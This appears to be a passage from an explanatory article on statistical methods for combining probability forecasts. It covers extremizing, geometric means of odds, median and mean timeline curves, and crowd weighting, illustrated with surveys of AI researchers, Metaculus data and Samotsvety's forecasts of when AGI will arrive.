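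*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) argues that sensible forecasters keep their answers closer to 50% because they know they are missing information. Each of the three people is therefore right to be cautious, but their combined forecast is too cautious because they are missing different information. In the paper's model, missing information multiplies a forecaster's log odds by a factor c, which is less than 1. If c is a half, log odds of 2 become 1. Setting a to 1/c reverses this.

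Their other reason applies mainly to the mean. If the best available probability is 90%, a forecaster can err upwards by at most 10 points but downwards by as much as 90. The mean will therefore fall below 90% even if errors in the two directions are equally common. The median avoids this problem, and averaging log odds arguably does too.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved a more general result about the linear pool. If two or more forecasters are each calibrated but their forecasts differ, any weighted average that gives weight to more than one of them is uncalibrated. The average is also underconfident, meaning it stays too close to the event's long-run frequency.

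For example, someone tosses three fair coins, and the event happens if at least two land heads. One forecaster sees the first coin and another sees the second. Each says 75% after seeing heads and 25% after seeing tails, and both are perfectly calibrated. Their average is 75% when both see heads, although the event is certain, and 25% when both see tails, although it is impossible. The average still beats either forecaster alone, with an expected Brier score of 0.156 against 0.188, but a person who saw both coins would score 0.125.

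*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extended the theorem to forecasts of quantities, such as economic growth, and gave an intuitive explanation. A calibrated forecaster with more information gives forecasts that vary more from one question to the next, because the information separates likely events from unlikely ones. An aggregate that used everyone's information should therefore vary at least as much as the best-informed person's forecasts. But averaging forecasts reduces variation, and so does taking their median.

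The theorem is easy to misapply because it assumes that every forecaster is calibrated. If they are all overconfident, their average may already have about the right level of confidence, and extremizing it would make it overconfident again.

### When extremizing makes a forecast worse

If the three people who said 60% had all read the same report, they would have one piece of evidence between them. The right aggregate would be 60%, and moving it to 77% would count that evidence three times. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) show more formally that the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. But the probabilities alone don't show how large the overlap is.

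*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives a formula that covers exaggeration as well. Suppose two forecasters have independent evidence but state log odds that are k times too large. The correct factor is then

a = 2/k

If neither exaggerates, k is 1 and the factor is 2. If both double their log odds, the factor is 1 and the plain geometric mean of odds is correct. If they exaggerate even more, the factor falls below 1 and the aggregate should move towards 50%. Baron and colleagues mention later work in which the best factor for some groups was less than 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

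There is a further problem with moving aggregates away from 50%, which is that 50% is often the wrong starting point. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have found evidence *for* rain, and pooling their evidence should raise the probability. Ordinary extremizing lowers it because 30% is below 50%. With a = 1.5 the forecast falls to 22%, while moving it away from 20% by the same factor raises it to 36%. They therefore define extremizing as a move away from the base rate b, the event's usual frequency:

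L* = ln(b / (1 − b)) + a × [L − ln(b / (1 − b))]

The choice of b, the base rate, can matter more than the choice of a. With a = 1.5, the five forecasts from the opening example give 11% if the base rate is 50%, and 35% if it is 5%. For a recurring event such as rain, the base rate can be calculated from past records. No such record exists for transformative AI, so anyone extremizing a forecast of it has to choose the base rate by judgement, and that choice determines whether extremizing raises or lowers the forecast.

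People who forecast AI progress probably also share much of their evidence, since they can all read the same benchmark results and widely discussed reports. On a platform that displays the current aggregate, they may also have taken each other's opinions into account. Both are reasons to extremize less than in the examples with independent evidence.

### Tests on real questions

The theory doesn't specify the right factor, so researchers have estimated it from past forecasts. In the first year of IARPA's forecasting tournament, 1,973 people answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Baron and colleagues took 80 questions with two possible outcomes and split the forecasters on each question by their self-rated expertise. For each group, they found the value of a that gave the best Brier score.

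| Forecasters and method | Brier score without extremizing | Best a | Brier score with best a |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 0.187 | 2.43 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 0.176 | 1.78 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 0.196 | 3.08 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 0.184 | 2.34 | 0.153 |

Extremizing improved all four aggregates, by between 9% and 29%. It also changed which method was best, since the median did better than the mean before extremizing but worse afterwards. The less expert group needed larger extremizing factors, which fits the idea that people keep their probabilities closer to 50% when they think they are missing more information. In the model, the best factor for the median shows how strong this tendency is. By this measure, self-described experts gave log odds about 56% as large as the group's combined information would have justified, and the others about 43%.

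The most surprising result is that the less expert group ended up with the best score, 0.139. This probably reflects the method more than expertise. Baron and colleagues chose each factor using the same questions on which they scored it, so the gains are larger than a forecaster could have expected in advance. Leaving out one question at a time barely changed the factors, so no single odd result produced them, but the same factors might not work for other forecasters or in another year.

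In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested an extremized average of log odds on forecasts by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. This method beat several widely used ones. The unextremized version, the geometric mean of odds, still did better on these forecasts than the mean or the median.

A larger sample comes from 899 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. With newer forecasts weighted more heavily, the mean had a Brier score of 0.122, the median 0.121 and the geometric mean of odds 0.116. Extremizing the geometric mean with a = 1.55 improved its score to 0.111. The methods ranked in the same order under the logarithmic score. The differences between them are small compared with their lead over a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved "yes", which would have scored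 0.230.

The Metaculus data also show that a good factor can easily go out of date. The value of 1.55 was close to the best in hindsight. On an earlier set of 847 questions, a factor of 2.5, similar to those in the tournament, worsened the logarithmic score from −0.371 to −0.387. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, which removed most of the reason to extremize. Over roughly the last 200 questions in one comparison, extremizing with a factor tuned on the previous 100 did about as well as not extremizing.

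*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared only the mean and the median, using sets of thirty forecasts per question from forecasting tournaments. The median, which is less sensitive to outliers, generally did better, as it had in the IARPA data before extremizing.

Overall, the geometric mean of odds did better than the plain mean in these tests, with the median usually in between. There is strong evidence that extremizing helped in the early tournament data, but much weaker evidence that it helps in general. It makes sense for a group that has been underconfident on recent, similar questions, using a factor estimated from those questions, but not for every aggregate.

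### A worst-case argument for extremizing

Someone combining forecasts with no past record to learn from might want a rule that works tolerably well whatever the experts know. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) treat this as a contest in which the aggregator chooses a formula, and an adversary then chooses what each expert knows to make that formula perform as badly as possible.

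An unrestricted adversary can defeat any formula for combining forecasts. Suppose that two people each see a different coin toss and forecast whether the two results differ. Each always says 50%, even though together they know the answer for certain, and no formula can recover it from two forecasts of 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume, roughly, that an additional expert adds less when the aggregator already has more of the other experts' information.

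A method is scored by how much it reduces expected squared error compared with forecasting the prior, which is the expected outcome before anyone has evidence. A score of 100% would match somebody who had all the experts' information and knew how it fitted together. With five experts, picking one at random guarantees a score of at least 20%. Averaging guarantees 33.6%, and no method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 36%. If the aggregator knows the prior, averaging and then moving the result away from the prior by the best fixed factor, which is called extremizing, guarantees 41.2%. For large groups of k experts, averaging guarantees about 1.87/k and extremizing about 2.60/k, and the best factor approaches √3, or about 1.73.

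This is a better reason to extremize than a factor fitted to old data, since it doesn't depend on any particular set of questions. But the proof concerns estimates of quantities, and its formula multiplies the plain average's distance from the prior. Applied directly to probabilities, the formula can give impossible results. With a prior of 50% and an average of 95%, a factor of 1.73 would produce 128%. Using the same factor on log odds avoids this, but the proof does not cover that version.

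It has nevertheless done well in practice. On the 899 Metaculus questions, moving the average log odds away from 50% by roughly this factor gave a Brier score of 0.111, the same as using the factor chosen in hindsight. Moving them away from 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", gave 0.106, the best of any method in that comparison. Nobody could have known the exact share beforehand, though it seems to have been fairly stable over time.

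Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that no fixed factor is good for every group. The best policy is not to extremize when all the experts have the same information, and to extremize a lot when their information is completely independent. The aggregator can't tell which case applies from the forecasts and the prior, so a factor near 1.73 is a compromise between the two. A lower factor is better for a group known to read the same sources.

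### Answers of 0% and 100%, and rare events

A forecast of exactly 0% has log odds of minus infinity, so if one person in a thousand gives it, the geometric mean of odds is 0% whatever the other 999 say, and extremizing can't change that. Similarly, a single forecast of 100% makes the result 100%. If the group includes both, the result is undefined, and *Every pooling rule has its world* points out that software that returns 50% in this case uses a convention rather than the rule. The mean and the median work normally with forecasts of 0% and 100%.

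This is a practical problem for surveys about AI, in which many people answer 0% or 100%. It prevented Adamczewski from using the geometric mean of odds when he reanalysed the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. One solution is winsorizing, which replaces extreme answers with less extreme ones, but the result then depends heavily on the cut-off. If the lowest of the five forecasters in the opening example says 0%, and the analyst replaces it with 1%, the geometric mean of odds is 15.1%. Replacing it with 0.1% gives 10.1%, and with 0.01% gives 6.6%. Adamczewski found that the mean of the survey answers roughly matched the geometric mean of odds when answers below 10% were raised to 10% and answers above 90% were lowered to 90%. This is a drastic adjustment, because some versions of the survey had asked about the 10% and 90% points.

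Another solution is to drop the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. In the same example, this leaves 10%, 20% and 30%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 18.6%, no matter how close to zero the lowest forecast was. But this method ignores the lowest forecast even if that forecaster knew the most.

The choice of method matters most for rare events, because a gap of a few percentage points can make one estimate several times larger than another. For forecasts of 10% and 0.1%, the mean is 5.05% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.0%. A government could justify spending about five times as much on preparing for a disaster if it used the mean rather than the geometric mean of odds.

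People who don't know may also say "fifty-fifty", which adds little error when the true probability is near 50% but a lot when it is small. If four people give an event a 1% chance and a fifth says 50%, the mean is 10.8%, the geometric mean of odds is 2.5% and the median is 1%. The mean comes almost entirely from the fifth person, who may know the least. But if that person has real evidence of danger, the median does not reflect it.

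The survey data contain a case almost this stark. When respondents estimated the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) within ten years, the mean answer was 6% and the median was 0%. For twenty years, the mean was 12.3% and the median was 2%. A newspaper could accurately report either the means or the medians, and readers would get quite different ideas of what AI researchers expect.

Past scores are little help in choosing between such figures. More than a third of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes", so a method could score well on them while being bad at distinguishing a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Even a thousand resolved questions about independent events would include only about ten occurrences if each event had a 1% chance, and about one if each had a 0.1% chance. Forecasters rarely have a thousand comparable questions about catastrophes.

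## How are many timelines combined into one?

Timelines are harder to combine than single probabilities because each forecaster has a whole curve in mind but usually states only two or three points on it. The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues shows how a published curve is calculated from such answers. Adamczewski later repeated the calculation with different choices at each step, showing which ones matter.

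### From three points to a curve

For each event, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents were given the probabilities and asked for the years, and the other half were given the years and asked for the probabilities. Grace and colleagues first cleaned the answers. For example, they changed "2033" to 10 where the question asked for a number of years. They also dropped answers in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative curve.

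They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are a family of smooth curves that start at zero on the day of the survey. With t as the number of years since then, the probability density is

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and the denominator keeps the total probability at 100%. The cumulative curve F(t) is the area under f up to year t. Fitting means searching for the k and θ that bring the curve as close as possible to the person's answers, which for three points (t_j, p_j) means making this sum as small as possible:

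Σ (p_j − F(t_j))²

Suppose someone gives HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers) a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These were the median answers among respondents who were given the probabilities and asked for the number of years. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 gives 10%, 50% and 88% for the same years. The fit is not exact because a curve with two adjustable numbers can generally match only two of the three points.

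The last step is to take the mean height of all n curves in each year:

F(t) = (1/n) × Σ F_i(t)

This is the linear pool from the previous section, applied to each year. The mean of 1,714 curves for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, and the mean of 774 curves for FAOL, the automation of every occupation, reaches 50% in 2116.

The researchers needed fitted curves to merge the two question formats, which gave quite different results. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away for people who were given fixed probabilities and 34 years away for people who were given fixed years.

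Some of the curves fit poorly. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the curve gave it 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. This can happen because squared error penalizes a gap of five percentage points near 99% no more than the same gap near 50%. Adamczewski estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He tried a logarithmic rule that penalizes gaps near 99% more heavily, several other families of curves, and curves of his own design that pass through all three points. None of these changed the combined curve much. This is probably partly because most of the original fits were acceptable, but he writes that he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones matter so little.

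The later part of the FAOL curve still deserves some suspicion. The half of respondents who received fixed years gave no probability for any date after 2073, so their probabilities between then and the median date of 2116 all come from the formula.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Grace and colleagues fixed a year and averaged the probabilities. It is also possible to fix a probability and average the years in which the forecasters' curves reach it. If t_i(p) is the year in which forecaster i's curve reaches probability p, the combined curve reaches p in the year

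t(p) = (1/n) × Σ t_i(p)

On a graph with years along the bottom, the first method averages the curves vertically and the second averages them horizontally.

Suppose an early forecaster spreads the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over 2027 to 2047, and a late forecaster spreads it evenly over 2037 to 2097. The early forecaster then gives an 87.5% chance that AGI will have arrived by the middle of 2044, and the late forecaster gives 12.5%. Averaging these probabilities gives 50%, so the combined median is 2044. Averaging the two forecasters' medians, 2037 and 2067, gives 2052 instead.

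| Timeline | 10% | 50% | 90% | Mean date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 2029 | 2037 | 2045 | 2037 | 5.8 years |
| Late forecaster | 2043 | 2067 | 2091 | 2067 | 17.3 years |
| Average of probabilities | 2031 | 2044 | 2085 | 2052 | 19.8 years |
| Average of years | 2036 | 2052 | 2068 | 2052 | 11.5 years |

The two combined timelines have the same mean date, but the average of years is much narrower. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler showed in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) that averaging quantiles (points such as the 10% or 50% date) always gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, with a lower variance.

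Averaging probabilities gives a wider timeline than averaging years because it counts disagreement between forecasters as uncertainty. In the example, the variance of the averaged probabilities is 392. Of this, 167 is the average of the two forecasters' own variances, and the other 225 comes from the 30-year gap between their mean dates. Averaging years leaves out the 225. The resulting timeline runs only from 2032 to 2072, although the early forecaster gives a 25% chance of arrival before 2032 and the late forecaster gives a 42% chance of arrival after 2072. A government deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival would see no chance of AGI before 2032 if it used the averaged years, but a one-in-eight chance if it used the averaged probabilities.

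Which result is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they rely on incompatible theories of how AI will develop, it makes sense to average probabilities, because AGI will arrive on one schedule or the other and not halfway between them. But if they share roughly the same theory and each dates AGI somewhat too early or too late, averaging years cancels part of the error.

The contrast is clearest for bell curves, which Taylor and Meng (2023) use to illustrate it in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*. Suppose one forecaster's bell curve is centred on 2035 and another's on 2050, each with a standard deviation of five years. Averaging probabilities gives a curve with two humps, while averaging years gives a single bell curve centred on the middle of 2042, a time both forecasters consider fairly unlikely.

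The theorem by Ranjan and Gneiting in the previous section implies that averaging the probabilities of calibrated forecasters gives a timeline that is too wide, which favours averaging years. However, individual forecasters often give ranges that are too narrow, and averaging years does not widen them, which is a reason to average probabilities instead.

The evidence is also divided. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the methods on professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation, and averaging quantiles did better, even when the averaged probabilities were already overconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, found the opposite across 49 studies of expert judgement. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the accuracy of the averaged quantiles in 28 of the studies and that of the averaged probabilities in only two, about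 as many as chance would produce. Taylor and Meng report that in other fields, such as electricity prices and wave heights, sometimes one method does better, sometimes the other, and sometimes neither. They propose averaging along a slanted line between the vertical and the horizontal, with the angle tuned on past forecasts.

Nobody can tune that angle for AGI, because there are no past arrivals to tune it on. Economists who forecast growth soon learn how wrong they were, but no one has had such feedback on an AGI date, so overconfidence is a serious worry. Forecasters also disagree partly because they have different theories of AGI. Both are reasons to average probabilities rather than years.

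### Median curves and merged questions

The mean of the years is useless for the AI researchers' survey. The mean answer for the number of years until HLMI has a 90% chance of existing was 457,000, while the median was 50. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years, so one such answer in about 220 is enough to produce that mean.

The median usually avoids this problem by giving the same curve in both directions. If one forecaster's curve is higher than another's in some year, it has also reached that height earlier. The curve in the middle when the forecasts are sorted by probability is therefore also in the middle when they are sorted by year. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had not found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora et al., 2013) had already provided one that holds under certain conditions. One exception is an even number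 of forecasters, if the median is the average of the two middle values. With two forecasters, as in the example above, the median is the mean, so the direction matters again.

Adamczewski used the median for his preferred estimate, though he had very low confidence that it improved on the mean. He also merged the answers on HLMI and FAOL because he considered the two questions nearly the same. The table compares his result with that of the original method.

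| Question | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His version of the original method puts the FAOL median at 2110 instead of the published 2116.)

The merged curve reaches 80% in 2103, before either of the curves for the separate questions. This is because it uses the median, which starts below the mean in the early years and later rises above it. Merging alone could not have made the curve reach 80% before both of the others, because the mean of the merged answers has to lie between the means for the two questions.

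The answers on FAOL show why. For 2040, most respondents give a probability close to zero, and a minority with high probabilities pulls the mean up. For 2080, the answers form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. For 2500, most respondents are almost certain that FAOL will have happened, and the remaining doubters pull the mean down. The median follows the majority, so it rises later and then more steeply than the mean. The pattern for HLMI is the same but weaker. The mean probability of HLMI within ten years was 18% and the median 10%, while within forty years they were 55% and 50%.

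A median curve can therefore suggest much more confidence than the group has. The median curve takes 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for the mean HLMI curve and almost 800 for the mean FAOL curve. For someone worried about early arrival, the mean is more informative because it still reflects the minority who expect AI soon.

The main argument for merging the two questions concerns how people use the results. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the much later FAOL date. A single estimate would stop readers from picking the date they prefer. He also points out that the original analysis already merges answers to fixed years with answers to fixed probabilities, so anyone who objects to combining different framings should object to that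 merger too.

The merged date depends on how the two questions are weighted. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, and Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two equal weight. Counting each respondent once would have moved the merged date towards the HLMI answers. The merged date also doesn't show the gap between the answers to the two questions, which is among the best evidence that researchers don't have firm views on these dates. It seems best to publish the merged curve together with the separate ones, as Adamczewski suggests.

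He recommends reporting two points, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single median date. AI Impacts plans to use his code for later surveys. It ran another survey in 2024, and its October 2025 *FAQ* listed the results as coming soon. If a future headline uses the merged median, readers should compare it with 2073, not 2047, because otherwise the change of method would look like a 26-year delay.

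### Forecasters who answer "never"

Some forecasters think an event may never happen, a view they cannot easily express as a date. Müller and Bostrom left out the people who answered "never". Grace and colleagues kept them, using the 100,000,000-year figure for their answers, and found that the exact number made no difference to the results. In a mean of probabilities, such a person counts as 0% in every year, so if 4% of a group answer "never", the group's curve cannot rise above 96%.

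Partial doubt that machines will ever do every job is harder to record, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that they never will, the fitted curve can only represent that doubt as a very late arrival.

The Forecasting Research Institute handles this better in LEAP, by asking separately for the chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100 and for the date if it does. Let q be the answer to the first question and G(t) the timeline from the second. The overall timeline is

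F(t) = q × G(t)

The median expert gave q as 80%.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when G(t) reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. A straight line between the points for 2050 and 2065 reaches that level in 2057, seven years after the Institute's headline date. The superforecasters also gave 80%, so their median of 2047 means an overall chance of about 40% by then. The correction would be larger for a group with a lower q, and if q were below 50%, there would be no median date before 2100.

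These figures are approximate, partly because of the straight line and partly because the product of two medians is generally not the median of the products. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 100%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 10%, 40% and 27%, and the median of those is 27%.

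If the first and third panelists swapped their answers to the second question, their overall chances would be 90% and 3%, and the median would be exactly 40%. The shortcut works in that case because the panelists who are most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. This is probably roughly true of real forecasters, but we can't confirm it from the published medians. The Institute could remove the uncertainty by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

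### Disagreement and sampling error

Grace and colleagues drew a narrow band around their combined curve and labelled it a 95% confidence interval. To get such a band, an analyst draws a new sample at random from the respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the mean curve. The analyst repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the band. It shows how much the mean might have changed if a different sample of similar researchers had answered.

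The band is easy to mistake for the range of expert opinion, which is far wider. When respondents gave the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. That suggests a standard deviation s of about 34 percentage points. The standard error of a mean is

SE = s / √n

With about 850 people answering in this format, the standard error of the mean is only 1.2 points, so the 95% interval extends a little over two points on either side of the mean. With four times as many respondents, the interval would have been half as wide, but the disagreement among them would have been about the same. The interval was narrower in the 2023 survey than the year before, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample and not to any convergence of views.

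Adamczewski replaced the confidence interval with a shaded area covering the middle half of the individual curves. The shaded area runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. He chose the middle half because an area covering 95% of the curves would have filled nearly the whole graph. Some of this spread comes from differences in question wording and format, so it somewhat overstates how much the researchers would disagree if they all answered the same question.

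Neither range measures how accurate the forecasts are. A survey of a million people could measure the average opinion almost perfectly, but that opinion could still be wrong by decades.

### Combining published forecasts

Some organisations combine forecasts that are already aggregates. In its *Literature Review of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Timelines* (2023), the research group Epoch AI collected five forecasts from explicit models and five based on judgement. Eight staff members weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, and Epoch averaged their weights. It then fitted gamma curves to the published points, much as Grace and colleagues did with individual answers.

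Epoch combined the model-based forecasts by taking the weighted mean of their probabilities, treating each weight as the chance that a model's assumptions are right. This gave a median date of 2089. It combined the judgement-based forecasts by taking the weighted geometric mean of their odds, which gave a median of 2045.

The first of these dates is very sensitive to the method. The five models' medians were 2052, 2064, two dates after 2100 and one after 3000. Averaging those years with Epoch's weights gives a date after 2100, while their weighted median falls between 2052 and 2064. So the same models and weights can give an AGI date in the 2050s, in 2089 or in the next century.

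The combined probability also depends on the weights. Half of the total weight went to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates how much computation AI will need by comparison with the brain and with evolution. It gave a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050, while three of the other four models gave 11% or less. It therefore supplies about four-fifths of the combined probability for 2050. Staff members' weights for it ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. If only one person's weights were used, the combined probability for 2050 would be between about 16% and about 41%, depending on the person.

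The judgement-based forecasts agreed more closely, with medians between 2039 and 2060, but they were not independent. The most trusted one came from eight members of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters chosen partly for their records on Metaculus, and Metaculus was the second most trusted. A third was Cotra's personal timeline, derived from an updated version of her model. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five groups working separately would be. Epoch's staff also gave Cotra's timeline twice as much weight as the 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers.

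The choice of formula mattered less within the Samotsvety team. Atkinson, who worked on Epoch's review, fitted gamma curves to the team's forecasts and combined them with the geometric mean of odds. This gave a median of 2043, and he found the results similar to the team's own.

Epoch AI warns that its sources do not all define the event the same way. Samotsvety forecast a system that could pass a demanding Turing test, the AI researchers forecast HLMI, and one of the models estimated when a computer could emulate a whole human brain. The AGI Timelines Dashboard, run by Goodheart Labs, has the same problem because it combines questions from several forecasting platforms and markets into a single index.

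An average across different definitions is meaningful if it averages probabilities. Suppose forecasters give weakly general AI a 70% chance by 2031 and a stricter form of general AI a 40% chance. The average, 55%, is the chance that a definition picked by tossing a coin will have been met by 2031. That could be useful to someone who can't decide which definition matters, but it is not the probability of any particular event, and no outcome could show whether it was right. Averaging the median dates is harder to defend, because nobody expects any particular event in the resulting year.

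Such an index can also change when one of its questions resolves, even if no one changes their forecasts for the others. If an AI meets the weaker definition and the index drops that question, the figure falls from 55% to 40%. If the index keeps it at 100%, the figure rises to 70%.

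## How many forecasters are needed, and whose forecasts should count most?

Averaging helps because forecasters make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Suppose N people each estimate the year in which AGI will arrive. Each person's error has a standard deviation of s, and r is the average correlation between two people's errors. The variance of the summed errors consists of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, and taking the mean divides it by N²:

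V = (1/N²) × [N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] = s² × [r + (1 − r)/N]

As more people join, the second term in the last brackets shrinks towards zero, but r stays. It represents the error that forecasters share, for example because they have all read the same misleading report. Dividing s² by V gives the number of independent forecasters who would do as well as the group:

N* = 1 / [r + (1 − r)/N]

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
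|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, two thousand forecasters are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 2.7. If s is ten years, the mean of two thousand forecasts has a standard error of 5.5 years, compared with 6.1 years for ten forecasts. The usual survey formula, s/√N, ignores shared errors and would give a standard error of less than three months for two thousand forecasts.

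Nobody can measure r for AGI dates yet because the forecasters' errors are still unknown, but their revisions suggest that r is well above zero. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, tracked a group of prominent AI forecasters and found that everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may have been right, but they were reacting to much the same news.

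Adding one forecaster with different sources can improve a crowd's forecast more than adding thousands of similar forecasters. When r is 0.3, the mean of a very large crowd has a variance of 0.30 s². Suppose another forecaster is as accurate as a typical member but makes errors unrelated to the crowd's. Giving this person 23% of the weight lowers the variance to 0.23 s², which no number of additional like-minded people could achieve. But this person would have almost no effect on a simple average of 2,001 forecasts.

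### Measured gains from larger crowds

Metaculus data show a similar flattening. Smaller crowds can be simulated by drawing thousands of random samples of forecasters from questions that had at least 150 early forecasters. The average Brier score improves as the samples grow, with each doubling improving it by roughly the same percentage as the last, or slightly less. The score also varies less from sample to sample, but most of that reduction comes from the first 30 forecasters. These results probably overstate the benefit of adding forecasters, because a small sample often misses the newest forecasts, which tend to be the best.

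On Metaculus, questions with twice as many forecasters had Brier scores about 0.012 lower on average, although popular questions may simply be easier.

Forecasters who copy the displayed aggregate would raise r, but *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* reports little sign that Metaculus forecasters do this, or that they do it more as the crowd grows. A good score doesn't prove that someone has contributed much. *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* notes that a forecaster can score very well by copying the crowd, and that a bad forecast can improve the aggregate. For example, if the crowd's forecast is 40% and the event happens, a forecast of 99% pulls the aggregate in the right direction even if 60% would have been more sensible.

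The Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA tournament, provides evidence about smaller groups. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) examined 136 questions from the project's last season, scored on the 0-to-2 Brier scale, where lower is better. A simple average of all ten superforecaster teams, 139 people, scored 0.166. Random pairs of teams, 24 to 28 people, averaged 0.176. Both did much better than a simple average of more than 300 ordinary forecasters, which scored 0.228.

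### Weighting by recency and past accuracy

Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast on a question and numbers them from oldest to newest. Forecast number n receives a weight proportional to

w(n) = e^(√n)

The Community Prediction is the weighted median, the point with half of the total weight on either side. On a question with 2,000 forecasters, the newest 200 have about 90% of the weight. The result is about as stable as an average of 170 equally weighted forecasts, which reduces accuracy only slightly if errors are correlated at 0.3. But because recent forecasts have so much weight, the Community Prediction for AGI can move when different people submit forecasts, even if nobody has changed their mind.

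The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so if a question receives no new forecasts for two years, the old ones keep the same weights.

Metaculus used to publish a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people who had outperformed their peers and then extremized the result. It scored slightly better than the Community Prediction over the lifetime of yes-or-no questions, averaging 0.280 compared with 0.261 on a logarithmic scale where higher is better.

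The Good Judgment Project favored accurate forecasters much more heavily. In its last season, its formula gave the most accurate ordinary forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one. *Are markets more accurate than polls* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that assigned weights from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best, then raised them to the fourth power, so the best forecaster counted 10,000 times as much as the worst.

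Weighting forecasters by past accuracy is useful only if past accuracy predicts future accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between ordinary forecasters' rankings in one season and their rankings when they returned for another. Past rankings are therefore informative, but many people near the top will have been partly lucky.

No questions about AGI dates have resolved, so forecasters' track records on them can't be calculated. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* examines an alternative: scoring people immediately by comparing their forecasts with those of their peers. This can identify skill when the crowd is usually about right. But if the crowd's AGI date is 20 years off, the method will give more weight to people who share the mistake than to people who don't.

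A simpler approach is to keep only the best forecasters, though the evidence is mixed. The superforecasters did far better than a crowd three times their size. On Metaculus, however, groups of the 5 to 30 people with the best records never clearly beat the whole crowd, and did worse on average on questions with at least 100 forecasters. Even removing the people with the worst records made the aggregate slightly less accurate.

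The small size of these groups is probably not the whole explanation, since 30 people should be enough to get most of the benefit of averaging. More likely, a few good forecasters soon have outdated forecasts unless they keep returning to the question, whereas a large crowd always includes someone who has seen the latest news. Superforecasters also worked in teams and shared information. Selecting forecasters therefore seems most useful when the organisers can get them to keep working on the questions.

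### Samotsvety's AI forecasts

In 2022, eleven members of the Samotsvety forecasting team gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 73% chance of arriving by 2100. Individual answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%. In January 2023, eight members answered again, and Samotsvety (2023) published everyone's numbers.

| | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 20% | 31% | 40% |
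| Chance of AGI by 2050 | 44% | 63% | 75% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 67% | 81% | 93% |
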